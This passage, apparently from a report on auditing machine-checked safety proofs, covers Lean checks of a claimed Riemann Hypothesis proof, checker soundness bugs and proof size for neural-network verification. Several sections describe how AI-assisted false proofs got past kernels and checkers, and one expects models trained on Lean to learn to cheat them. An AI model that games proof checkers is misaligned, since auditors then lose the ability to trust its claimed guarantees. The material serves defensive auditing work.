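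Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean? On 21 November the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, jointly announced that the proof met all four criteria. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement, which IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted in full. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks.

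| Question | Evidence | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's existing definition | Mathlib's maintainers and experts in number theory |
| Does the code compile? | All modules compile, and separate builds give the same export file | Dozens of volunteers, and Sutherland |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two comparison tools find an exact match | The two communities, and Sutherland |
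| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | Several independent checkers accept the export | The two communities, and Sutherland |

To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. They then used comparator and a second tool, con-leche, to compare that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library.

For the fourth question, nanoda accepted the exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, running on 80 threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted every module, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on computation steps. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland's log showed that the five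 main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Some of Sutherland's checks were still running when the communities announced their verdict. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), his log showed that a re-check of the full export by Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end test were unfinished as of 22 November. The joint statement of 21 November had named the official kernel among the checkers run on the export. Both accounts can be true if someone else finished that run first. Sutherland had already put all the modules through the kernel, which should cover the same steps.

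The five theorems cover the original hypothesis and a generalisation to a family called Dirichlet L-functions. As menow.fr points out, they don't cover every wider family of L-functions, so Alpöge has not settled all versions of the hypothesis. A reader can see that limit in the theorem statements without reading the proof.

Sutherland told Scientific American that the probability of something being amiss was "approximately zero". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but it leaves out the export program. If that program garbled some proof steps and the checkers still accepted the result, they would have verified a different proof of the same statement, which is harmless. A garbled statement would be more serious. Comparator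 puts both the trusted file and the submission through the same export program, so an error that affected both copies alike could escape the comparison. Lean's manual therefore lists comparator's own supporting code among the things an auditor still has to trust.

On the day of the announcement, someone claimed to have found a flaw, and the claim spread widely on social media, but Singal reported in early December that experts still regarded the proof as sound. A critic of a formal proof must point to a specific fault, whether a wrong definition in the statement, an unwanted axiom, or a step that several checkers wrongly accepted, and others can then check that fault. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians,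 so we can infer little from the listing about whether the proof is correct.

### What this means for safety proofs

Length alone no longer prevents an auditor from checking the logic of a safety proof. Reading Alpöge's proof would take one person about 41 years, but nanoda checked it in less than half an hour. If checking time grows in proportion to length, a proof a thousand times longer would take nanoda about 19 days on the same machine. The auditor also doesn't need to recruit many volunteers, which would probably be hard for a proof about one company's controller.

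Checking a proof about a neural network could take much longer than one would expect from its line count, because such a proof, like Flyspeck's non-linear inequalities, consists largely of numerical bounds. If the braking lemma needed a million pieces, at 13 minutes each, one processor would take about 25 years to check them. The pieces don't depend on each other, so a thousand processors would need nine days. These figures are only a rough guide, since Flyspeck ran on older software and a different proof assistant, but even this pessimistic case is practical for a system that matters.

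The Riemann Hypothesis case is much weaker evidence about the other parts of an audit, because the verifiers had a trusted statement before they had a proof. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the hypothesis since 1859. The formal version in Mathlib is one line, which Alpöge didn't write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it 16 months before the proof appeared. The same project also used Mathlib's theory of these functions to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong. By contrast, a company that wants to show its controller is safe may need a new statement for that controller, and may ask the same AI to write both the statement and the proof.

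Another machine-written library is closer to that situation. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents had turned the text into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is about the length of Alpöge's proof, and a checker can check the logic in much the same way, but the library has no single line that experts could vet in advance. The agents had to translate the definitions and theorems as well as the proofs, so anyone who wants to rely on a result has to compare its formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original text.

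## Errors in the checker, and how independent checkers limit them

One soundness bug is enough to prove anything. Suppose a kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1. To show that the vehicle obeys the speed limit, multiply both sides by $v - 20$:

$$0\cdot(v-20) = 1\cdot(v-20), \quad\text{so}\quad v = 20.$$

The speed is therefore at most 20, whatever the controller does. Multiplying by $v - 21$ instead "proves" that the vehicle is speeding. People looking for soundness bugs in Lean usually try to prove `False`, which has no valid proof and from which any other statement follows in one step.

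A bug in one part of the kernel therefore casts doubt on every theorem the kernel has accepted, even those unrelated to that part. In practice the damage is usually smaller, because once the developers have fixed the bug, anyone can recheck old proofs, and only those that relied on it will fail. Bugs that nobody has found yet are more worrying because they can't be fixed this way.

### The bugs of 2026

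Ordinary testing does little to find soundness bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a second Lean kernel, notes that these bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never thought of the error, and so never wrote a test for it. Someone who deliberately looks for cases the developer overlooked is more likely to find these bugs, and AI systems have made that search much easier.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug that Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 28 July they fixed another. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), published on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including these two, and one further change that may fix a sixth. Only two of the five affect an auditor who uses comparator, the sandboxed comparison tool, and neither does if the auditor also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

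Other proof assistants have the same problem. Tristan Stérin reported an AI-assisted search that found seven proofs of `False` that Rocq's kernel accepted. The search found none for Lean's official kernel, but it did find some for independent Lean checkers. Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that for all he knew a monstrous new one would turn up the next day.

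Counts of reported soundness bugs are a poor basis for choosing a proof assistant because they depend on where and how hard people search. Broekhoff (2025) mentions that nobody had reported a kernel soundness bug in Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. Its kernel may have been better, or it may just have gone out of use before AI systems could attack it.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

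The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 5 leads to 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The conjecture was still open in the summer of 2026, and extensive computer searches had found no counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a copy of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker, accepted it. Listing the proof's axioms didn't reveal the problem either, because the list was empty (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

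*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Lean's kernel didn't check one part of certain complicated data type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression took a component out of a record, nanoda didn't verify that the record was of the stated type. The false proof contained an ill-formed expression of this sort in the part that Lean's kernel skipped, so neither program rejected it.

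On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura's team pushed a fix one hour later, and Lean (2026) announced a repaired version the same day. Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in nanoda earlier, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. The copy of nanoda that accepted the proof was therefore out of date, and a current one would have rejected it. Lean's announcement warned that the kernel bug could be exploited even against comparator, and urged anyone who handles potentially malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

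It is unclear how much of this an AI did, who found which fault, and whose idea it was to combine them. De Moura writes that Kumar produced the proof with AI assistance. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the nanoda fault had come to light just before, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because models strong enough to make them had just become available. Max, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* with a colleague called Thomas, says second-hand that Kumar found the bug and jokingly used it to help launch his company.

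According to Brossard, de Moura expects more cases because AIs are so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

Max says that every reviewer of the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. The proof passed a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Thomas, who reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, describes a simple test for this, which is to write the same definition as ordinary Lean source. Lean then reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. An auditor can automatically run this test on every definition in a proof and inspect the ones that fail.

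Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a later case will be harder to catch. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it but still take 48 hours or more to find the flaw. Max expects labs to train models on Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, and the models to learn to cheat. Thomas also expects cheating, but he thinks most hacks are too brittle to survive expert examination, because a proof reaches the checkers as a plain data file that experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways. His main worry about size is a small exploit inside an enormous proof, since a language model can easily write 100 million lines.

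Any disproof of the Collatz conjecture is news, so experts were bound to look for the trick. A false proof about an AI system would probably get less attention, because a conclusion such as "the vehicle keeps to its speed limit" would surprise nobody.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Lean can also accept a false theorem without any fault in the kernel. With `decide +kernel`, the kernel evaluates each function from its logical definition. With native evaluation, Lean instead compiles the function to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, so the kernel never repeats the computation. The compiler and any special machine-level code that replaces a library function for speed therefore become part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its theorem.

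Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean between the logical definition of a low-level function and its compiled code. The function extracts a piece of a text. For a tiny piece at an extremely large position, the definition gave the empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. It was therefore possible to prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty and by native evaluation that it wasn't. The security firm derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the result. The firm found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

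Lean's developers had a first fix ready about 90 minutes after the report and merged it within roughly three hours. They took five days to remove the disagreement completely. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the fault.

The command `#print axioms` exposes this trick. For the false proof, it printed Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. In October 2023, contributors to the Zulip Chat Archive discussed this safeguard, a change that would make compiled computations depend on a named axiom. One of them suggested that the axiom could simply state `True`. Such an axiom adds nothing to the logic, but an auditor needs only its name, which still appears in the list.

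An auditor can refuse any proof that depends on native evaluation. The auditor loses very little by doing this for the speed controller with 65,536 possible inputs, because the kernel can do the computation itself. The decision is harder for a large neural network, where the proof may need far more arithmetic than the kernel can do in a reasonable time. If the auditor accepts the extra axiom, which states that a particular program gave a particular answer, someone can test it by writing a separate program in another language, with another compiler, and comparing the answers.

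### How much a second checker helps

Say a bad proof has a 1% chance of getting past any one checker, and call this probability $p$. If two checkers fail independently, both accept the proof with probability $p^2$, which is 0.01%. But they may have some faults in common. Let $s$ be the share of faults in one checker that the other also has. If one checker accepts the bad proof, then with probability $s$ the other has the same fault and accepts it too. Otherwise it accepts with probability $p$, as before. So

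$$P(\text{both accept}) = p\,[\,s + (1-s)\,p\,].$$

If one fault in ten is shared, the chance that both checkers fail is $0.01 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the figure for independent checkers, but still far below the 1% for a single checker.

| Number of checkers | Chance that all accept, with independent faults | Chance that all accept, with one fault in ten common to all |
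|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

When checkers share a fault, adding a third barely helps, because the remaining 0.1% comes from that fault. An auditor would do better to replace one of the checkers with a program written from scratch.

Separate checkers can share a fault, as Lean4lean and the official kernel did. Lean4lean is a separate program in a different language, but its developers ported its treatment of data type definitions from the official kernel, and de Moura reports that the July bug came with it. For an auditor who ran both in early July, the second acceptance would have given no extra protection against that bug.

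The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, provides wider evidence. In late November 2026 it compared 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, and six of those nine accepted the same one. That is much more overlap than chance would produce, although two pairs among the six have names that suggest shared code, such as metalean-slow and metalean-fast. These results don't give a value of $s$ for the main checkers, which made no mistakes here. The tests also cover only faults that someone has already thought of.

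Claude Code did all the work on one of the six, vow-lean-kernel, according to its Lean Kernel Arena page. The page describes the checker as sound by construction on whatever it accepts, but the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs. AI systems make new checkers easy to write, but ten checkers from the same model may well share a mistake, so their number is a poor guide to how independent they are.

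Running more than one checker takes little processor time. The arena's measurements for Mathlib are about 34 minutes for the official kernel, 16 for nanoda and 17 for con-leche, so running all three takes about twice as long as running the official kernel alone. A second checker also helps developers, because if two checkers give different results for the same file, at least one is wrong or incomplete. A June presentation (Lean, 2026) gave this as a reason to support independent kernels, a month before the Collatz case.

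The calculation above assumes that bad proofs hit faults at random, but an author may search for faults deliberately. Suppose that at any given time each checker has a 20% chance of containing a fault that this author can find and use. The 20% is made up, and nobody knows the real figure. Both checkers then contain such a fault 4% of the time, and the author may be able to combine the two faults, as in the Collatz proof. A second checker therefore makes the author's success five times less likely, instead of a hundred times. Up-to-date software lowers the chance of a usable fault, since old versions contain faults that are already public.

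An auditor can also keep the exported proof and recheck it each time developers fix a fault in the kernel. A proof that relied on that fault will then fail the check, though the controller may already have been on the road for a year.

### Checkers that come with a proof of correctness

A formal proof that a checker is correct can rule out faults that nobody has thought of. Con-leche has such a proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. In the arena's tests, con-leche accepted none of the invalid proofs and declined to judge three of them. It also declined six of the 150 valid ones, including the test named after Cedar, Amazon's language for access-control rules. Declining is safe, but the auditor then needs another checker for those proofs, perhaps one that has not been proved correct.

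Con-ron, a checker in Rust, has the same totals as con-leche in these tests and takes a little over half the time on Mathlib. Matching totals alone don't make it as trustworthy, because con-leche's correctness proof applies only to con-leche. To extend the proof to con-ron, someone would also have to prove that the two checkers always give the same verdict.

Mario Carneiro and others are still using Lean to verify lean4lean, which checks all of Mathlib in about 40 minutes. Thomas lists nested data types among the last areas that still need a formal treatment. The July bug was in that area, so the verification had not yet covered the code that contained it.

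Candle offers the most complete guarantee of the four. The CakeML project describes it as a fully verified clone of HOL Light. Candle runs on the project's programming language, also called CakeML, whose compiler has its own correctness proof, so the guarantee extends from the logic to the machine code that the processor executes. In outline, the proof shows that only the kernel's functions can create a theorem and that every theorem the program outputs is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. Candle can't check a Lean proof directly because Lean uses a different logic. Someone would have to translate the proof, and an auditor would then have to trust the translation of the theorem statement or compare the two statements by hand, as in Flyspeck.

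These guarantees all depend on assumptions about the logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for the whole of Lean accepts no false theorem therefore needs an assumption that goes beyond Lean's own logic. Broekhoff gives the usual assumption, which is that ZFC, the standard form of set theory, is consistent together with inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. If that is true, Lean is consistent. Mathematicians have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, so a flaw in this assumption is a much smaller worry for a safety proof than an ordinary programming error in the checker.

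A proof that a checker is correct also needs a formal definition of the rules the checker should enforce, and that definition could be wrong. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* says that the definitions of the logic and of the program that reads the input still matter for its verified checkers. Thomas would like Lean's logic to have a written mathematical definition, because its rules are currently, in effect, whatever the kernel accepts.

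The program that checks the correctness proof may itself have a soundness bug, but this circularity is fairly harmless. The correctness proof is a single public proof whose authors have little reason to cheat, and anyone can run several different checkers on it. A bug would have to let an honest mistake through all of them, which is much less likely than a bug that a determined attacker can exploit. Once the correctness proof has passed, an auditor can rely on it for every later proof, including proofs by authors who do cheat.

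The compiler is a more practical concern. Con-leche and lean4lean are Lean programs, and a proof in Lean is about the logical definitions of their functions, but the auditor's machine runs compiled code. The Trail of Bits example shows that compiled code can differ from those definitions, and a difference in the wrong place could make a verified checker accept an invalid proof. Candle's verified compiler removes this risk, but Candle still depends on the operating system and processor behaving as its proof assumes.

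Hardware can also fail or be attacked. Rowhammer, for example, changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. A proof about software can't rule this out unless it includes a model of the memory chip. To guard against accidental hardware errors, an auditor can repeat the check on a second machine with a different kind of processor.

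## Why proofs about neural networks grow long, and how to shorten them

Even a faultless checker must check the whole proof, and proofs about neural networks can be enormous, mostly because they split the claim into cases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. If we fix which units are active, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to bound. But different inputs activate different units, so the proof considers different combinations of active units as separate cases.

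Take a tiny speed controller with one unit, which adds

$$s(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 - \tfrac{v}{10}\right)$$

to the vehicle's speed in each time step. The braking lemma requires $s(v) \le 20 - v$ for all $v \le 20$. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to prove such bounds, supposes that some speed violates the lemma and looks at both cases.

- If the unit is active, then $v \le 10$ and $s = 1 - v/10$. A violation means $1 - v/10 > 20 - v$, so $v$ is more than 21, which contradicts $v \le 10$.
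- If the unit is inactive, then $v \ge 10$ and $s = 0$. A violation means $0 > 20 - v$, so $v$ is more than 20, which contradicts $v \le 20$.

A unit is undecided if some allowed inputs activate it and others don't. With $k$ undecided units, a proof can have $2^k$ cases. At 1 KB a case, twenty undecided units give 1,048,576 cases, or about 1 GB of proof, and forty give over a trillion cases, or about a million gigabytes.

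Verifiers are designed to avoid most of these cases. They first compute a range for each unit's input, which often shows whether the unit is active. If the lemma covered only speeds from 12 to 20, for instance, the unit above would always be inactive and wouldn't need to be split. The verifier also splits one unit at a time and stops as soon as it reaches a contradiction. If three splits are enough in one part of the problem, it doesn't split the other undecided units there.

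A verifier can also split the range of inputs. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, computes a linear lower bound on the quantity of interest over a box of inputs. If the bound is too weak, the program cuts the box into smaller ones, which give tighter bounds, and tries again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Splitting suits a controller whose only input is its speed. But if each input's range must be cut into ten pieces, six inputs need a million boxes, and an image has thousands of inputs.

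### Certifying one case

Within a single case every constraint is linear, and a short list of weights, like the multipliers that `linarith` finds, can prove that no violation exists. Suppose the constraints in some case are $x \le 1$ and $y \le 2x + 1$, and a violation would mean $y \ge 4$. Move everything to the left, so that each constraint says that something is at most zero, and add them up with weights 2, 1 and 1:

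$$2(x - 1) + (y - 2x - 1) + (4 - y) \le 0.$$

The variables cancel and leave $1 \le 0$, which is false, so the three constraints can't all hold.

The weights are a certificate, which is data that an untrusted program supplies with its answer so that a simpler program can check it. The checker already has the constraints, so it needs only the weights. It rejects any weights that are negative or don't produce a contradiction. Suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory, by a theorem called Farkas's lemma.

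These certificates are small. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction among constraints on $d$ variables never needs more than $d + 1$ nonzero weights. The example has two variables and uses three nonzero weights. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that if the checker uses exact fractions, checking time is proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers.

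A complete proof is a tree that splits into cases, with a certificate at the end of each branch. The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root match the network and the property. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a unit in the network, so a proof that omits a case fails. At the end of each branch, it checks the certificate's weights.

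### Verifiers that produce proofs

Network verifiers are complicated programs written for speed, and most use rounded arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving such a program correct is usually infeasible. It is therefore easier to have the verifier produce a proof for each result and to trust only the program that checks the proof.

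In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs. They tested it on ACAS-Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, where Marabou reported that 113 properties held. The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million final cases in total. The checker rejected the certificates for 77 of these cases, spread over 16 proofs. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic showed, in under 20 seconds each, that all 77 cases were contradictory. Marabou's answers were right, but the rejected certificates contained bad weights, probably because of rounding. An auditor who rejected every claim whose proof had a bad certificate would have rejected 16 true claims.

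The checker in those tests was an ordinary program that could have had bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a replacement in the proof assistant Imandra, which computes with exact numbers. By 2025 they had formally proved that if the checker accepts a tree, no violation exists. It accepted all 456 proofs in their tests, on networks with 32 and 137 ReLU units. Each check took about 25 seconds on average, while Marabou took 5 to 6 seconds to find the proof and its own checker took a few hundredths of a second to check it. The correctness proof also didn't cover a shortcut that Marabou uses to derive tighter bounds from the way ReLU units behave, so the team switched it off, although larger networks need it.

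In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured proofs that do use the shortcut and found a way to shorten them. Marabou stores every bound it derives, along with a certificate, even if nothing later depends on it. Their program traces which bounds each final case depends on and deletes the rest. It also looks for bounds that a case uses but can do without. Suppose the weighted sum in some case has to be below zero and comes to −2, and one stored bound accounts for −1 of that. Without the bound the sum is still −1, so that case doesn't need it. The checker runs on the shortened proof, so nobody has to trust the program that shortened it.

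| Networks | ReLU units | Certificates per proof, original and shortened | Checking time in seconds, original and shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 and 8,017 | 0.32 and 0.11 |
| Text classification | 128 | 55,067 and 10,119 | 5.9 and 0.96 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 and 51,284 | 13.8 and 2.6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 and 52,890 | 66 and 7.8 |
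| Digit recognition | 1,750 | 49,202 and 8,820 | 1,633 and 266 |

The figures are averages over the problems that every version of the program solved. A network with 300 units could in principle need $2^{300}$ cases, a 91-digit number, but the average proof had only about as many certificates as 18 undecided units would produce.

The averages leave out the hardest problems. The original program ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance problems. When the program deleted only the bounds that nothing depended on, none of those 57 ran out of memory, but 29 still hit the five-hour time limit. For the digit network, 67 of 189 problems timed out even with the version that solved the most.

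The number of certificates in a proof is a poor predictor of how long the proof takes to check. The digit network's proofs had about a sixth as many certificates as the collision-avoidance proofs but took 25 times as long to check, so each certificate took about 150 times as long. This is probably largely because the digit network has 30 times as many weights between its hidden layers, all of which appear in the constraints. Before the proofs were shortened, one of the digit network's took longer to check than the 1,278 seconds Marabou needed to find it. A checker saves time by skipping the dead ends of the search, but a verifier that splits cases reaches few dead ends, because nearly every case it examines has to appear in the proof.

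A verifier can reduce the number of final cases, which deleting stored bounds doesn't do, by replacing the network with a smaller one that behaves at least as badly and proving the property for that one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) divides such a proof into two parts, which show that the small network is safe and that its bounds also hold for the original. If the small network has ten fewer undecided units, the maximum number of cases falls by a factor of 1,024. The original may still be safe if the small network is unsafe, so the verifier then has to try a less drastic simplification.

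All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of weights. Language models also contain operations that aren't linear even after a case split, so Marabou's certificates don't apply to them directly. A verifier has to enclose each curved function between straight lines, and somebody has to prove the enclosure is correct.

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) treat fast verifiers of the α,β-CROWN type as untrusted and use Lean to check the verifiers' exported bounds against a formal definition of the network. Their system includes formal definitions of attention and other parts of a language model, but covers much less than the software people normally use to build networks. A version of the full α,β-CROWN search within Lean is still in progress. Proofs about networks also need to be connected to proofs about the systems those networks control.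 *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes a tool, Vehicle, that connects network verifiers to proof assistants, but importing and checking the verifier's proofs is still future work. Until that works, a theorem like `speed_limit` has to assume that the verifier's result about `brake` is correct.

### Certificates of hundreds of terabytes

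SAT solving is the best guide to what happens when certificates get very large. A SAT solver searches for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true. If there are none, it can write out a proof that none exist. Mathematicians have used such solvers to settle problems with far too many cases for a person to check.

One of these is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Can you divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$? The formula has one variable for each number, and the variable is true if the number is in the first group. For every such triple, such as 3, 4, 5, the formula requires that the three variables are neither all true nor all false. You can divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 this way, but not the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean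 Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found the impossibility proof in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

Anyone can reconstruct the 200-terabyte proof from a published compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, about 3,000 times smaller. The certificate saves storage and download time, but checking the result still requires rebuilding the full proof and going through it.

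*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a check of this result by a program that itself has a formal correctness proof. The work had four parts:

| Task | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem again, in 1,000,000 separate cases | 508 days |
| Convert the proof to a more detailed format | 871 days |
| Check that the million cases cover every possibility | 12 minutes |
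| Check each case with the verified checker | 2,608 days |

The proof grew from 175 to 389 terabytes in the conversion. Checking took about five times as long as solving, or nearly seven times if you count the conversion. A verified checker was also several times slower than the search in Desmartin and colleagues' tests. The check was still practical because the cases are independent, so 800 processors could get through them in a little over three days. The checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, so an auditor doesn't need a machine that can hold the whole proof at once.

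The largest example here is *Schur Number Five* (2017), which proves that you can colour the numbers from 1 to 160 with five colours without ever giving $a$, $b$ and $a + b$ the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 161. The proof is over two petabytes (2,000 terabytes) compressed, and a verified checker accepted it. By comparison, Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean source come to less than one gigabyte, if a line averages 50 bytes. *Schur Number Five* concludes that highly trustworthy systems can now validate any result from a SAT solver with a reasonable amount of computation.

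That is encouraging for network proofs, which also consist of many independent cases, each with a simple check. But if the verifier has to go through every combination, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. At 1 KB a case, two petabytes are enough for about 41 undecided units, and ten times as much storage would allow only three more. Bigger computers help with long proofs, but they can't keep up with exponential growth, which has to be addressed by finding a proof with fewer cases.

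### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Someone who understands how a network works can often treat many cases together in a proof. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to output the largest of $K$ numbers. Each transformer had one layer of attention, which sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output, and none of the other layers of an ordinary language model. They aimed to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

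The simplest proof consists of running the model on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy. However, with 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four and more than $10^{36}$ lists of 20.

A shorter proof uses what researchers have worked out about the model's internals. Suppose they think the model pays most attention to the largest number in a list and copies that number to the output. Then the proof can cover only 4,096 pairs of numbers instead of every list, and bound how much attention the smaller number in each pair can draw away from the larger. Because the proof no longer covers whole lists one by one, it has to use worst-case values for whatever it leaves out. For example, it may combine the most distracting second number with the most distracting third number, even if no list produces both worst cases at once. The proven accuracy is then lower than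 the real accuracy.

A proof about a neural network can be made shorter by accepting a looser bound. Gross and colleagues compared proof strategies that used different amounts of understanding of the model, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is poor, perhaps an accuracy of at least 3%, but it is still true. An auditor could therefore accept an explanation from an AI without trusting the AI, provided the program that turns it into a bound is correct.

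The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. A worst-case proof must assume that they all have the same sign. If there are 100 of them, each at most 0.01, they could add up to 1. With random signs, the total would typically be around 0.1 or less. In a deep network, each layer passes its errors on to the next, so the assumed total can soon far exceed the quantity the proof is about. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case bound with a heuristic estimate of typical behaviour, but then the result is no longer a proof about every input. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the model copies to its output.

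A bound on accuracy isn't enough for a safety property, because a proof of 99% accuracy on the 16.8 million lists still allows about 168,000 failures, and an attacker can search for one. The method can still help if the system has a margin of safety. If a controller never takes the vehicle above 15 m/s, a loose proof that it stays below 18 m/s is enough to show that it obeys a limit of 20 m/s.

*Evaluating Explanations* lists two continuations of this work, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Gross and colleagues named larger models with more kinds of layers as the next step, but there is still no compact proof of a safety property of a large language model. *BlockCert* (2025) takes a related approach to trained transformers, replacing each block of layers with an explicit substitute and certifying how closely the two agree. A simple program can recheck the certificate.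 But the certificate covers only a particular dataset, so it doesn't establish what the original block does with other inputs.

### What theory says about the shortest proof

An unsafe network always has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely an input that causes the violation. Safety is harder to prove. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that if every safe ReLU network had a proof of safety whose length grew only polynomially with the network's size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. If they differ, as most computer scientists believe, some safe networks have no short proof in any system with an efficient checker. But this result concerns the worst cases as networks grow, and it doesn't identify which networks those are.

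For weaker proof systems, we do know particular statements with no short proof. The pigeonhole principle says that $n + 1$ pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only $n$ holes. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with $n$. In a stronger system that also allows abbreviations for longer expressions, the length grows only polynomially. A proof assistant such as Lean can prove the principle for all $n$ at once with a short induction.

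Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that stronger systems can shorten some proofs by any amount. Consider the statement "this statement has no proof in system S with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols". If S is consistent, the statement is true, because a proof that short would also let S prove the opposite. S can prove the statement by checking that no shorter text is a proof, but the resulting proof has at least $10^{100}$ symbols. A system that also assumes S is consistent can prove it in a few lines, using the argument above, but the auditor then has to accept that extra assumption.

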